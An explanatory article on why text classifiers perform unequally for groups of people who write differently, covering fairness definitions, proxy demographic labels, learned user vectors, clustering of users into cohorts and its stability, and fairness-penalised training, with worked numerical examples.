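# Classifier performance gaps between groups of people who write differently, and loss functions that narrow them

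## Classifiers, groups of writers and missing group labels

A text classifier sorts pieces of writing into a fixed set of categories. Email services use one to catch spam, and voice assistants use one to decide whether a transcribed request is for music, the weather or a timer. Classifiers learn from examples, and they often learn the task better for some people than for others because people differ in dialect, vocabulary and phrasing. Measuring these gaps normally requires knowing each person's age, gender or ethnicity, which many datasets don't record. *Towards Classification Parity Across Cohorts* (Patel, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), a short study mostly by researchers at Amazon's Alexa division, proposed instead grouping people by how they use language, measuring the classifier's accuracy in each group, and retraining it with a penalty on unequal performance.

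One task in that study is to predict a review's star rating from its text. The classifier takes a review and returns a probability for each of the five ratings, and its answer is the most probable one. Training sets the classifier's many adjustable numbers, using reviews whose ratings the developer already knows. It also needs a loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives the right rating a low probability. The loss is usually −log p, where p is that probability. If a review has four stars and the classifier gives four stars a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22; at 0.1 it is 2.30. Training works through the reviews in small batches and adjusts the numbers slightly after each one to lower the loss. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, lowers the average loss over all the training reviews, regardless of who wrote them.

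A classifier can do well on its training reviews by memorising them, so developers judge it on a test set of reviews that they kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of test reviews for which the classifier's answer matches the stars. It is a coarser measure than loss, because a right answer with a probability of 0.51 counts as much as one with 0.99, although the losses are 0.67 and 0.01. Training can therefore change the loss a good deal without changing accuracy.

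Both figures are averages, and Aguirre and Dredze (2024), in *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, warn that a high average can mask poor results for small groups. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 test reviews come from people for whom the classifier is right 90% of the time, and 100 from people for whom it is right 60% of the time. Overall accuracy is 87%. If accuracy for the small group fell to 50%, overall accuracy would fall only to 86%, which a developer might attribute to chance. The same problem can arise in training, which minimizes average loss. With those proportions, a change that lowers the large group's average loss by 0.1 and raises the small group's by 0.8 still lowers the overall average.

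Patel and colleagues call such groups cohorts, which can be explicit or implicit. An explicit cohort is a group of people who share a recorded attribute, such as gender or country. British and American reviewers are explicit cohorts if the review site stored each person's country. An implicit cohort is a group of people who use language similarly, found by a clustering algorithm without using any recorded attribute. People who write long complaints full of slang might be an implicit cohort. The algorithm doesn't name the cluster, and its members may share a region, a profession or only a habit of using exclamation marks.

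Patel and colleagues looked beyond the recorded attributes for two reasons. Privacy concerns keep these attributes out of many datasets, and gender may not be the only attribute behind a classifier's unfair results. The second reason applies even when the records are complete. The distinction between the two kinds of cohort is a little loose, though. In Alexa's own data, the study treats requests with high and low speech-recognition confidence as explicit cohorts, reasoning that speakers of the same dialect will have similar scores.

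### Equal in what sense

There are many definitions of fairness between groups, and a classifier can satisfy one while failing another. Three of them bear on the 2020 study. They are easiest to state for a simpler task, deciding whether a review is positive (four or five stars) or not:

- Accuracy parity: the classifier is right equally often in every cohort.
- Demographic parity: the classifier calls the same share of reviews positive in every cohort.
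- Equalized odds: every cohort has the same true positive rate (the share of positive reviews that the classifier calls positive) and the same false positive rate (the share of other reviews that it calls positive).

The table gives invented results for three classifiers, each of which satisfies one definition and fails the other two. Each cohort has 100 test reviews, of which 80 are positive in cohort A and 50 in cohort B.

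| What is equal | Cohort | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share called positive | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | 90% | 60% | 84% | 80% |
| | B | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Odds | A | 90% | 40% | 80% | 84% |
| | B | 90% | 40% | 65% | 75% |
| Share called positive | A | 70% | 20% | 60% | 72% |
| | B | 90% | 30% | 60% | 80% |

The classifier with equal accuracy labels 60% of cohort A's negative reviews as positive but only 20% of cohort B's, so a classifier can be equally accurate for two cohorts and still make very different mistakes. For each kind of review, the classifier with equalized odds has the same error rate in both cohorts, yet its overall accuracy differs between them by nine points. This gap arises entirely because a larger share of cohort A's reviews are positive, and this classifier gets positive reviews right more often than negative ones. A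 difference in accuracy therefore does not prove that a classifier handles one cohort's language badly.

Demographic parity fits this task poorly. A perfect classifier would call 80% of cohort A's reviews positive and 50% of cohort B's, so it would fail the test. Aguirre and Dredze chose equalized odds for a similar reason, because demographic parity is a problem when the correct labels vary with demographic group. They also needed a version that handles more than two categories. For every pair of groups and every combination of true and predicted category, their version requires the ratio of the two groups' probabilities to lie between e^(−ε) and e^ε. At ε = 0, the two probabilities must be equal. One of their datasets consists of Trustpilot reviews, with the writers split into four groups by gender and age.

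Patel and colleagues cite demographic parity and equalized odds as background, and describe their change to the loss as a way of implementing them. They measure the standard deviation of accuracy across cohorts, but do not report how often the classifier predicts each rating in each cohort, or its error rates by true rating. Their "classification parity" is accuracy parity, and as the table shows, a classifier can have accuracy parity without either demographic parity or equalized odds.

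### Why the labels are missing

All three definitions require knowing which group each person belongs to, and often nobody knows. A review site, for example, does not need its users' ethnicity and may never have asked for it. When an organisation does ask, some people decline, and they are not a random sample. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem in American health care, where a patient's own statement is the best evidence of race and ethnicity but is often missing. Administrative records fill some of the gaps, with answers that a third party supplied or that patients had to pick from a short list. According to Aguirre and Dredze, most datasets that include demographic attributes cover only one, such as race or gender, so a developer with such data cannot check how well a classifier performs for Black women, for example.

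Developers may also lack group labels because the law in some settings forbids collecting them, as Liu, Do and colleagues (2023) point out in *Group fairness without demographics using social networks*. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids the use of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories cover race or ethnicity, health, sex life, sexual orientation, political opinions, religious and philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify a person. They don't include gender or age, so a company can compare its classifier's accuracy for men and women with only an ordinary legal basis for handling personal data, but it also needs an exception to compare ethnic groups.

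The EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception for using sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force from 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, replaces that provision, Article 10(5), with a new Article 4a. The new article extends the exception to companies that use high-risk systems built by others, and to companies that make or use other AI systems and models. The use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary to deal with biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

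*Article 4a*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists six further conditions. The company may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must limit re-use of the sensitive data, protect them with measures such as pseudonymisation, control and document who has access, and keep them from other parties. It must also record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The article does not require anyone to look for bias. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data-protection authorities had asked for similarly tight limits in January 2026.

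The exception probably changes little for a classifier of star ratings, because a misread review seldom affects anyone's fundamental rights. If the 2020 study's clusters of writing style do reveal the badly served users, the condition about other data also becomes harder to meet, because a company can less easily argue that only ethnicity data would identify them.

The GDPR is also being revised. The governments of the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their text keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It would let developers process personal data for AI without consent, on the basis of "legitimate interest". The rules for sensitive data would be much stricter. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), such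 data could be present in training data only incidentally, and a company that found them would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the system's outputs. This would not help a developer who wants to collect ethnicity data deliberately to test for gaps. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament does not expect to settle its own position until February 2027.

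Using implicit cohorts does not exempt a developer from these rules. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, which seems to include a set of numbers that a program has learned from one account's messages.

### Guessing the attribute from a name or address

The usual substitute for a missing label is a guess. For reviews from the site Yelp, which came without the writers' gender, Patel and colleagues ran the names through Genderize.io, a public tool that predicts gender from a name. American health researchers often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which guesses race and ethnicity from a surname and an address. It starts from census figures on how people with a given surname describe themselves, and adjusts them by the make-up of the neighbourhood. In its standard form the probability of a group is proportional to

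P(group | surname) × P(neighbourhood | group).

Suppose 30% of the people with some surname are Black and 70% are white, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white one to live in the neighbourhood in question. The weights are then 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and the probability that the person is Black rises from 30% to 63%. The real method does this for six groups at once. Where several groups share a surname and the neighbourhood is mixed, the result remains uncertain. Wastvedt and colleagues advise keeping the probabilities rather than rounding them to a single label, which loses information.

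Wrong guesses about which group people belong to distort the measured accuracy gap. In the simplest case, the guesser's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. Suppose there are two groups of 500 people with one test review each, and the classifier is right for 90% of the first group and 70% of the second. If the guesser puts a fifth of each group in the other, the first guessed group has 400 of its own members and 100 from the second, so its measured accuracy is 86%. The second guessed group's accuracy is 74%, which makes the measured gap 12 points instead of the real 20.

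If the guesser's mistakes are correlated with the classifier's, the measured gap can be too large or too small. Suppose each group has 500 people and the classifier is 80% accurate for both. The guesser mislabels 50 people, all members of the first group whose reviews the classifier got wrong. Measured accuracy is then 89% for the first guessed group and 73% for the second, so mislabeling one person in twenty has created a false gap of 16 points. Such a correlation is plausible in language data, because someone whose name is rare in the guesser's records may also write in a way that is rare in the classifier's training reviews.

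Wastvedt and colleagues derived a general expression for the distortion. For the error rate (one minus accuracy) of a group, measured in a large sample, it is

distortion = [(1 − m) · e · ε − m · (1 − e) · ε′] / s.

Here m is the group's error rate measured with guessed labels, e is the error rate over everybody, and s is the group's true share of the people. The term ε is the average of the guessed probability of membership minus the truth (1 for a member, 0 for anyone else) among people the classifier got wrong, and ε′ is the same average among those it got right. In the example with the 20-point gap, the better-served group has m = 0.14, e = 0.2, s = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and ε′ = −0.025. The distortion is 0.04, the difference between the measured error rate of 14% and the true one of 10%.

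Nobody can compute ε and ε′ without the true labels, so Wastvedt and colleagues suggest computing the gap for a range of plausible values and reporting the resulting range. Patel and colleagues made no such check on the Yelp data and give no error rate for the gender tool, so the gender gap they report on Yelp is less trustworthy than the one on Trustpilot, where gender was part of the users' metadata.

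Some group labels are inferred from the writing itself. For a set of tweets that Aguirre and Dredze used, an earlier team had inferred race from the sender's location and the words in the tweet, using African-American English as a proxy for being African-American. Such a label is close to an implicit cohort. Liu and colleagues compare people through their links in a social network instead of using groups, assuming that people with similar attributes are more likely to be connected. Patel and colleagues use groups but don't try to infer a person's gender or ethnicity from language.

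The researchers use a language model to learn a vector, a list of numbers, for each person from what that person has written or said in the past. A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into four implicit cohorts. The researchers train a classifier in the ordinary way and compute its accuracy in each cohort. They then add to the loss a penalty that grows with the difference between the best and worst cohorts, and train the classifier again.

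## Turning a person's writing into a vector

The vectors come from a language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text. The model represents each word in its vocabulary with a vector, called an embedding, which is adjusted during training. Patel and colleagues invented a word for each person, called an identity token, and put it in front of that person's sentences. If person 17 wrote "The chips were lovely", the model's input is "person17 the chips were lovely". The token's embedding is trained like any other word's, and after training it serves as the person's vector.

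The language model was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that processes one word at a time and keeps a running memory of the previous words. After each word, it uses this memory to assign every word in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is again −log p, where p is now the probability assigned to the actual next word. The identity token helps most near the start of a sentence, when there are few earlier words to indicate who is writing. After "I queued for a taxi", the token adds little because those words already show that the writer is probably British.

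*A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (2016) used a learned vector for each speaker to make a chatbot's replies consistent with one another. In the version described in *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), the network receives the speaker's vector again at every word, so it does not have to keep the information in memory from the start of the sentence.

### Why similar writers end up close together

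Each person's vector starts as random numbers, which training adjusts after each batch of sentences. A simplified model without the LSTM shows what this does. Let e be a person's vector, and let each word w have an output vector o(w). The model scores each word by multiplying e and o(w) number by number and adding up the products, and it turns the scores into probabilities. If the person writes w, one training step changes the vector to

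e + η · [o(w) − Σ p(v) · o(v)],

where η is the step size and the sum runs over all words v. The vector moves towards the word that the person wrote and away from the average of the words that the model expected.

Suppose Moira and Glen are both from Glasgow, every vector has one number, and the only two words are "lovely", with output +1, and "awesome", with output −1. Moira's vector happens to start at −0.5 and Glen's at +0.5, so the model gives "lovely" a probability of 27% for Moira and 73% for Glen. Both write "lovely". With a step size of 0.5, Moira's vector moves to 0.23 and Glen's to 0.77. Moira's moves further because the model had given her word a lower probability, and the distance between them falls from 1 to 0.54. If both go on to use "lovely" four times in five, both vectors settle near 0.69, where the model's probability for "lovely" is 80%. A Texan who uses "awesome" four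 times in five ends up with a vector near −0.69.

In the real model the corrections pass back through the LSTM, but people who write alike still cause similar errors, so their vectors receive similar corrections and tend to end up close together. They don't always, because a network with many adjustable numbers can make the same predictions from two quite different vectors, and any part of a vector that doesn't affect the predictions stays near its random starting value.

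### What the vector can hold

The vector can hold anything that differs between people and helps to predict their words, including dialect, favourite words, spelling and subjects. If the model also predicts where sentences end, the vector can hold a person's usual sentence length too. Some of these differences have little to do with the person. The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023; since extended to September 2026) cites Overdorf and Greenstadt's comparison of tweets, in which the average distance between an author's phone and desktop tweets was about 1.4 times the distance among the phone tweets alone.

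For a voice assistant, the text also contains the speech recogniser's mistakes. If the recogniser regularly mistranscribes one person's pronunciation of a word, the language model learns to predict the wrong word after that person's token. Aggazzotti, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution*, tested how much such mistakes affect speaker identification. They transcribed telephone calls with five recognisers, whose word error rates ranged from 14% to 32%, and measured how well several text encoders (programs that turn a text into a vector) could detect whether two transcripts came from the same speaker.

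Aggazzotti and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random same-speaker pair is scored as more similar than a random different-speaker pair, so guessing gives 0.5. LUAR, an encoder trained to recognise authors, scored 0.71 on human transcripts and between 0.67 and 0.74 on automatic ones. The best result came from a recogniser that got 21% of the words wrong. The researchers suggest that the mistakes reflect how a person speaks. If so, a cluster of Alexa users could consist of people whose speech the recogniser mistranscribes in the same way, even if they choose quite different words.

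The researchers then replaced every word in the transcripts with "lucubratory". The encoders still did better than chance until the researchers cut every utterance to ten words. Speakers apparently differed in how long they talked before stopping. This effect was much weaker in a version of the transcripts that started a new utterance at each interruption, so the effect partly reflects how the transcribers divided the calls.

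### Topic and style

Topic is the largest complication because it is very useful for predicting words. Suppose that knowing someone reviews restaurants raises the probability of "waiter" from 0.1% to 1%, which lowers the loss on that word by 2.30. Knowing that the person is Scottish might raise the probability of "lovely" from 50% to 80%, which lowers the loss by 0.47. If a hundred-word review contains ten words like "waiter" and two like "lovely", topic lowers the summed loss by 23 and dialect by 0.9. The earlier words of a review also reveal its topic, which reduces the advantage, but training still favors filling the vector with topic.

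If Glen reviews restaurants and Moira reviews garages, Glen's vector may end up closer to that of a Texan who reviews restaurants than to Moira's. Low accuracy in Moira's cluster might then mean only that garage reviews are hard to rate. Patel and colleagues suggest that implicit cohorts could reflect regional differences in language, but they don't report checking for the effect of topic.

*User Factor Adaptation for User Embedding via Multitask Learning* (2021) deliberately includes topic, building users' interests into their vectors on the grounds that interests affect both language and classification. This makes sense for improving a classifier for each user, but it's more of a problem when the aim is to find people whom a classifier serves badly because of how they write.

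In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) tested whether vectors meant to capture writing style were capturing topic instead. They built 210,000 training examples from comments in 100 Reddit communities. Each example had two comments by one author and a third by someone else. They trained the language model RoBERTa to give the two comments by the same author similar vectors and the third a more distant one. In one version, the third comment came from anywhere in the sample. In the others, it came from the same community or the same conversation, so topic was less help in telling the authors apart.

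The researchers measured AUC on pairs of comments from authors the model had not seen. They also gave the model a sentence and two candidates to match it with, one in the same style with different content and one with the same content in a different style. The last column of the table shows how often the model chose the candidate in the same style.

| Source of the other author's comment in training | AUC, other author from anywhere | AUC, other author from the same conversation | Chose style over content |
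|---|---|---|---|
| No authorship training | 0.61 | 0.53 | 5% |
| Anywhere | 0.77 | 0.58 | 24% |
| Same community | 0.72 | 0.68 | 32% |
| Same conversation | 0.71 | 0.69 | 42% |

The model trained on comments from anywhere loses most of its advantage over guessing when the two authors are in the same conversation, so it had relied heavily on topic. The model trained on conversations scores almost the same on both tests. All its different-author pairs shared a conversation, but only 27% of its same-author pairs did, so it could have merely learned to treat shared content as a sign of different authors. Wegmann and colleagues argue that it didn't, because such a model would have scored noticeably differently on the two tests. Even the model trained on conversations chose the candidate that matched in style only 42% of the time, less than guessing would give, although the task is hard because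 the wrong candidate shares many words with the original sentence.

Training the 2020 language model doesn't involve a second author, so its developers couldn't pick one from the same conversation to control for topic. They could instead remove topical words before training, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Wang cites an experiment by Stamatatos in which replacing the less frequent words with a placeholder raised accuracy from 66% to 75% at identifying who wrote a newspaper article on a new topic. When Fincke and Boschee masked content words for a neural encoder, the share of searches that found the right author among the top eight fell from 22.5% to 19.9%. Masking removes some of a writer's characteristic word choices along with the topic.

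Another approach is to train on artificial sentences that have the same meaning but differ in one feature of style, such as formality. The StyleDistance encoder learned partly from such sentences. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) uses separate encoders for style and content. The separation may never be complete, though. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) finds that authorship vectors owe much of their success to style, but cautions that some aspects of writing belong to both style and content. A habit of always mentioning the price is one example.

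### People with little text, and new people

Only a person's own sentences directly adjust that person's token. After one sentence each, Moira's and Glen's vectors were still 0.54 apart, entirely because of their random starting points. Repeating each sentence many times during training would bring the vectors closer, but it would also fit each vector to whatever that one sentence happened to contain. Someone who says "lovely" four times in five and "awesome" otherwise has a 20% chance of saying "awesome" in a single training example. Over 25 uses, the chance of saying "awesome" more often than "lovely" is below one in a thousand.

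The problem arose with a chatbot called *Tartan* (2018), whose developers tried to learn user vectors from brief conversations. The resulting model matched less than 10% of utterances to the right user. They blamed the small number of utterances per user and went back to counting words. Text length matters for author recognition in general. On a German benchmark by Kiefer and colleagues, which Wang cites, systems judging whether two texts had the same author improved from a score of about 0.78 at 25 words to nearly 1 at 900 words, which is more than many customers ever write in reviews.

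Patel and colleagues don't report how much text they required from each person, or how many numbers each vector had. If many people in their data wrote very little, those people were assigned to cohorts partly by chance. Like random mistakes in guessing gender, this would tend to make a real accuracy gap between cohorts look smaller.

A person who arrives after training has no token. *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings* (Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2020) builds word vectors for a new user from gender, age, location and religion, but many datasets lack some of these attributes. A more practical solution is to add one token, keep the rest of the language model fixed, and train only the new vector on the person's first sentences. *Personalized Language Model Learning on Text Data Without User Identifiers* (2025) describes this method for language models that adapt to phone users.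 It also points out that a fixed vector sent to a company's servers works as a new user ID, so deleting the account name does not make the data anonymous.

*POLAR* (Bento, Buzelin and colleagues, 2026) is the recent system most similar to the 2020 method. It puts a user token before every post and trains BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. It discards users with fewer than two posts and balances each batch across users so that prolific writers don't dominate. It hides the user token more often than other words, and adds a term to the loss that moves the user's vector towards the average vector of the post's words. This gives the vector a useful direction even when a user has few posts.

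Bento and colleagues tested their method on 1,140 human Twitter accounts and 1,140 bots that used language models. The vectors separated the two groups well, although training had not used the labels. This is encouraging for identity tokens, but dialects of English differ much less than people and bots do. They also converted all text to lower case, so the vectors can't record whether someone uses capitals.

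### Encoders that need no identity token

A developer today would probably start with a pretrained encoder. The encoder turns each of a person's texts into a vector, and averaging these vectors gives the person's vector. The encoder doesn't need retraining for new people. Vectors for people with little text are noisy, but they don't depend on random starting values. Some authorship encoders, including LUAR, take several texts at once and learn how much weight to give each part.

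The choice of encoder matters a great deal, because the most common kind learns to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings rather than similar styles. Aggazzotti and colleagues tested an encoder of this kind on pairs of transcripts in which the same speaker discussed different topics or different speakers discussed the same topic. It had an AUC of 0.46 on human transcripts, worse than guessing. Hiding the nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs raised its AUC on automatic transcripts by 0.32 on average.

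*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on 96 datasets. The table shows five of the stronger models. CISR is the encoder that Wegmann and colleagues trained on Reddit conversations, STAR was trained to recognise authors from social media, blogs and books, and DeBERTa is a general language model without any authorship training. All scores are out of 100, but they are comparable only within a column because the measures differ between columns.

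| Encoder | Finding the same author | Preferring style to content | Dialect | Demographics | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleDistance | 50 | 44 | 57 | 34 | 18 |
| CISR | 46 | 32 | 55 | 33 | 15 |
| STAR | 67 | 14 | 49 | 41 | 26 |
| LUAR (CRUD version) | 78 | 11 | 42 | 35 | 20 |
| DeBERTa (large) | 63 | 19 | 43 | 35 | 21 |

The encoder that is best at finding an author is the worst of the five at weighting style over content, probably because people tend to return to the same subjects. StyleDistance and CISR do best on dialect, so they are the natural candidates for finding groups that write differently. However, the dialect score comes from only three datasets, and StyleDistance was trained on two of the eleven datasets that test style against content. Without those two, its lead over CISR in that column shrinks to about two points.

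The clustering scores are low throughout. Rivera Soto and colleagues used a version of k-means, the algorithm in the 2020 study, and gave it the correct number of groups. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match between clusters and true groups, the best model scored 26, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a strong encoder of meaning, scored 3. These tests mostly cluster single texts, and averaging over many texts by one person should reduce the noise. Even so, an encoder's clusters need checking before anyone treats them as dialects.

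A chatbot could compare the texts instead, but this would take a lot of computation for a large set of users. In a small test, LUAR ranked the correct author first 83% of the time, compared with 59% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and used less than a 750th of the computation. Newer chatbots may do better.

These methods usually produce one vector per person, which is often too simple. In *Consistent yet Contextual*, Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026) modelled 40,000 writers of Reddit comments, books, emails and Wikipedia text, each with at least 100 texts of 100 words or more. They let each writer have between one and seven styles and chose the number that best predicted texts they had held back. Only 21% of the author models had a single style, 61% had two to four, and the rest had five or more. Allowing several styles also made it easier to identify who had written a new text. Even with ten texts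 per writer, the best number of styles averaged more than two. If someone writes terse complaints and long, chatty recommendations, their average vector falls somewhere between the two. It may resemble neither and put that person in a cohort with people who write differently.

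## Grouping the vectors into cohorts

Patel and colleagues sorted people's vectors into implicit cohorts with k-means, an algorithm that divides vectors into k clusters, where the developer chooses k. It has four steps:

1. Pick k starting points, called centres, for example k of the vectors at random.
2. Assign each vector to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the vectors assigned to it.
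4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no vector changes cluster.

Suppose six people have the one-number vectors 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10, k is 2, and the starting centres are 1 and 2. The person at 1 goes to the first centre and everyone else to the second, which moves to their mean, 6.4. The people at 2 and 3 are now nearer to the first centre, so they switch. The centres move to 2 and 9, nobody else switches, and the algorithm stops. No step raises the sum of the squared distances between the vectors and their centres. Here it falls from 53.2 after the first move to 4 at the end. A person who arrives later joins the cluster with the nearest centre.

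Patel and colleagues set k to 4 and gave no reason. They don't report how many people were in each cohort, what those people or their writing had in common, or whether a second run would have produced the same cohorts. The cohorts might have been different, because they depend on k, the random start and the scale of the vectors.

### What changes the cohorts

Minimizing the sum of squared distances is not a useful way to choose k, because adding clusters always allows a lower sum, down to zero when each person has their own cluster. For the six people above, the lowest possible sum is 77.5 with one cluster, 4 with two and 2.5 with three. The third cluster only splits one of the natural trios, and there are four equally good ways to do it. K-means also returns k clusters even when the data contain no groups.

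If k, the number of cohorts, is too small, a larger cohort can hide a badly served group, just as the overall average can. But too large a k leaves few people in each cohort, which makes the accuracy estimates noisy.

The random start can change which groups k-means finds. Suppose the first number in each vector reflects dialect and the second reflects topic. Moira and Glen, from Glasgow, are at (0, 0) and (0, 2), and two Texans, Dale and June, are at (3, 0) and (3, 2). Moira and Dale review garages, while Glen and June review restaurants. If the starting centres are Moira's and Dale's vectors, k-means separates the Glaswegians from the Texans, and the sum of squared distances is 4. If the starting centres are Moira's and Glen's vectors, k-means separates the garage reviewers from the restaurant reviewers. The sum is then 9, but the algorithm stops because everyone is already nearest to their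 own group's centre. The usual remedy is to run k-means from many random starts and keep the result with the lowest sum.

The scale of the numbers can change which clusters are best. If the topic numbers double, the sum for the dialect clusters rises to 16 while the sum for the topic clusters stays at 9, so the topic clusters are now best. In the 2020 study, the scale came from the language model's training, which favors large differences in whatever best predicts words.

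A vector's length also affects which cohort k-means assigns it to. An occasional writer's vector stays near its starting values. If these are small, k-means might put occasional writers together regardless of how they write. Dividing each vector by its length prevents this, but magnifies the noise in the vectors of people who wrote little. Patel and colleagues don't say whether they rescaled their vectors.

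### Checking stability

A developer can check stability by clustering twice and comparing the results, usually with the adjusted Rand index. It looks at every pair of people and is equal to

(A − E) / (M − E),

where A is the number of pairs who share a cluster in both results, E is the number expected by chance given the cluster sizes, and M is the average number of pairs who share a cluster in each result. Identical clusterings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. If a second run on the six people put the person at 8 with the lower trio, A would be 4, E would be 2.8 and M would be 6.5. The index would be only 0.32, although just one person had moved.

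Clusters of texts are often only moderately stable. *TriTopic* (2026) reports that standard methods often score about 0.72 for agreement between runs. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write medical notes, three runs that differed only in their random seed sorted the same findings into 17, 20 and 21 clusters, with an average agreement index of 0.73.

Changing only the seed of the clustering algorithm may not be enough to test whether cohorts are stable. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) clustered vectors for mouse neurons and found that retraining the network that produced the vectors changed the clusters more than changing the clustering seed did. Identity tokens also start from random numbers, so a proper test of implicit cohorts would retrain the language model before each clustering run.

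Miller and Alexander (2025), in *Moving Past Single Metrics*, also varied the data. They clustered 30,000 political Twitter biographies, then repeated the clustering 100 times with a random 80% of the biographies, 100 times with a random 80% of the numbers in each vector, and 100 times with different seeds. They also followed the clusters as k rose from 1 to 20 to see which persisted and which broke up. They concluded that no single k is best and that choosing one involves a trade-off between detail and simplicity.

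Clusters can be stable even when k is wrong. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering Stability*, gives the example of three groups, two of which are close together. With k = 2, k-means with a good enough start merges those two every time. She recommends rejecting very unstable clusterings, but is less sure that the most stable one is always the best. Stability scores also tend to get worse as k rises, even in data without groups, so comparing values of k fairly requires a baseline, such as the same vectors with their numbers shuffled.

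For a fairness check, the most important question is whether the same people land in the worst-served cohort each time the clustering is rerun. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) tested one cluster in a similar way. The researchers had sorted records of a language model's reasoning into four clusters, one of which contained most of the records from a second model. They reran k-means from 50 random starts, and in 42 of those runs most of the second model's records fell into the matching cluster.

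### Ignoring the errors or seeking them

The 2020 study formed its cohorts from language alone, without using the classifier's errors. Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues (2019), in *FAIRVIS*, took the same approach with recorded features such as sex, race and native country. Their program groups people with k-means, and the user chooses the number of clusters and the performance measure for ranking them.

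FairVis describes a cluster by the features that have the same value for nearly all its members. It identifies these features by their low entropy, −Σ s log s, where s is the share of members with each value. For sex, the entropy is 0.06 in a cluster that is 99% male and 0.69 in an evenly split one. The numbers in a language vector don't correspond to named features like sex, so implicit cohorts must be described in another way, such as by the words their members use unusually often.

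Other methods look for clusters with poor results. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) studied a program that the Dutch student-finance agency used from 2012 to 2023 to decide whom to investigate for wrongly claiming a grant for living away from home. The government apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background. The paper's method starts with everyone in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which the outcome varies most. In this study, the outcome was whether the program had rated a student as high risk. The method stops when further splits would make the clusters too small.

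For 2014, the method grouped 214,599 students into three clusters. The program had rated 3%, 19% and 50% of the students in these clusters as high risk, and an estimated 10%, 17% and 41% had a non-European migration background. The differences in risk are unsurprising because the researchers clustered students by education, age and distance from their parents, the same three characteristics the program used to calculate risk. The match with migration background is more informative because neither the program nor the clustering used it.

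Clustering methods that use errors to form groups need separate data for measuring the gap. In the extreme case, an algorithm that could group people in any way would put everyone misclassified in one cluster and report an accuracy of 0% there. When Holstege and colleagues simulated data with no real differences between clusters, their method still found gaps in the data it had clustered, but not in new data. In the Dutch audit, they therefore held out 20% of the students for testing. They also used a stricter significance threshold because they were testing several clusters. Clustering that ignores errors doesn't need separate data unless the developer tries several values of k and reports the one with the largest gap.

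Clustering is optional. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) sets a minimum group size, such as 20% of people, and estimates the highest average loss in any group at least that large. With user vectors, we would train a second model to predict each person's loss from their vector, then average the loss over the 20% of people with the highest predictions. This method doesn't require choosing k, but the people it selects may have little in common except that the classifier performs poorly on them, which makes the problem harder to diagnose.

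### LOGAN

Zhao and Chang (2020), in *LOGAN*, combined clustering with a search for gaps between known groups. Their algorithm divides texts into clusters so as to minimise

C − w · Σ (a − b)².

C is the k-means sum of squared distances, a and b are the classifier's accuracies for the two groups within a cluster, and the sum runs over all clusters. The weight w controls how strongly the algorithm favours clusters with large gaps, and w = 0 gives ordinary k-means. Zhao and Chang tried weights from 1 to 100 and kept the one that produced the most clusters with a gap. They started with ten clusters and merged small ones into their neighbours. They counted a gap only if the cluster had at least 20 texts from each group.

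A BERT classifier that labels online comments as toxic or not was right for 90.2% of the 97,320 test comments. The groups were comments that mention white or Black people, and comments that mention men or women. The table shows the classifier's accuracy for each group, both over all the group's comments and within the cluster with the largest gap.

| Where | White | Black | Gap | Men | Women | Gap |
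|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 80.8% | 76.0% | 4.8 | 79.8% | 81.6% | 1.8 |
| Worst k-means cluster | 75.9% | 53.8% | 22.1 | 70.2% | 82.8% | 12.6 |
| Worst LOGAN cluster | 76.7% | 55.2% | 21.5 | 80.2% | 57.1% | 23.1 |

The overall race gap of 4.8 points is not much larger than the 2.4 points that Zhao and Chang found between two random halves of the comments. Within individual clusters, however, the race gap can exceed 20 points. Frequent words in the LOGAN cluster with the largest race gap included "trump", "supremacist" and "kkk", while those in the cluster with the smallest gap were general words such as "people" and "think". The classifier's lower performance on comments that mention Black people therefore seems to come mainly from comments about racial politics.

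For race, LOGAN did little better than plain k-means. Six of its eight clusters had a gap of at least 5 points, compared with five of eight for k-means, but its largest gap was slightly smaller. LOGAN's advantage was much clearer for gender. It found a cluster in which the classifier did far worse on comments about women, although across all comments the classifier did slightly better on those about women.

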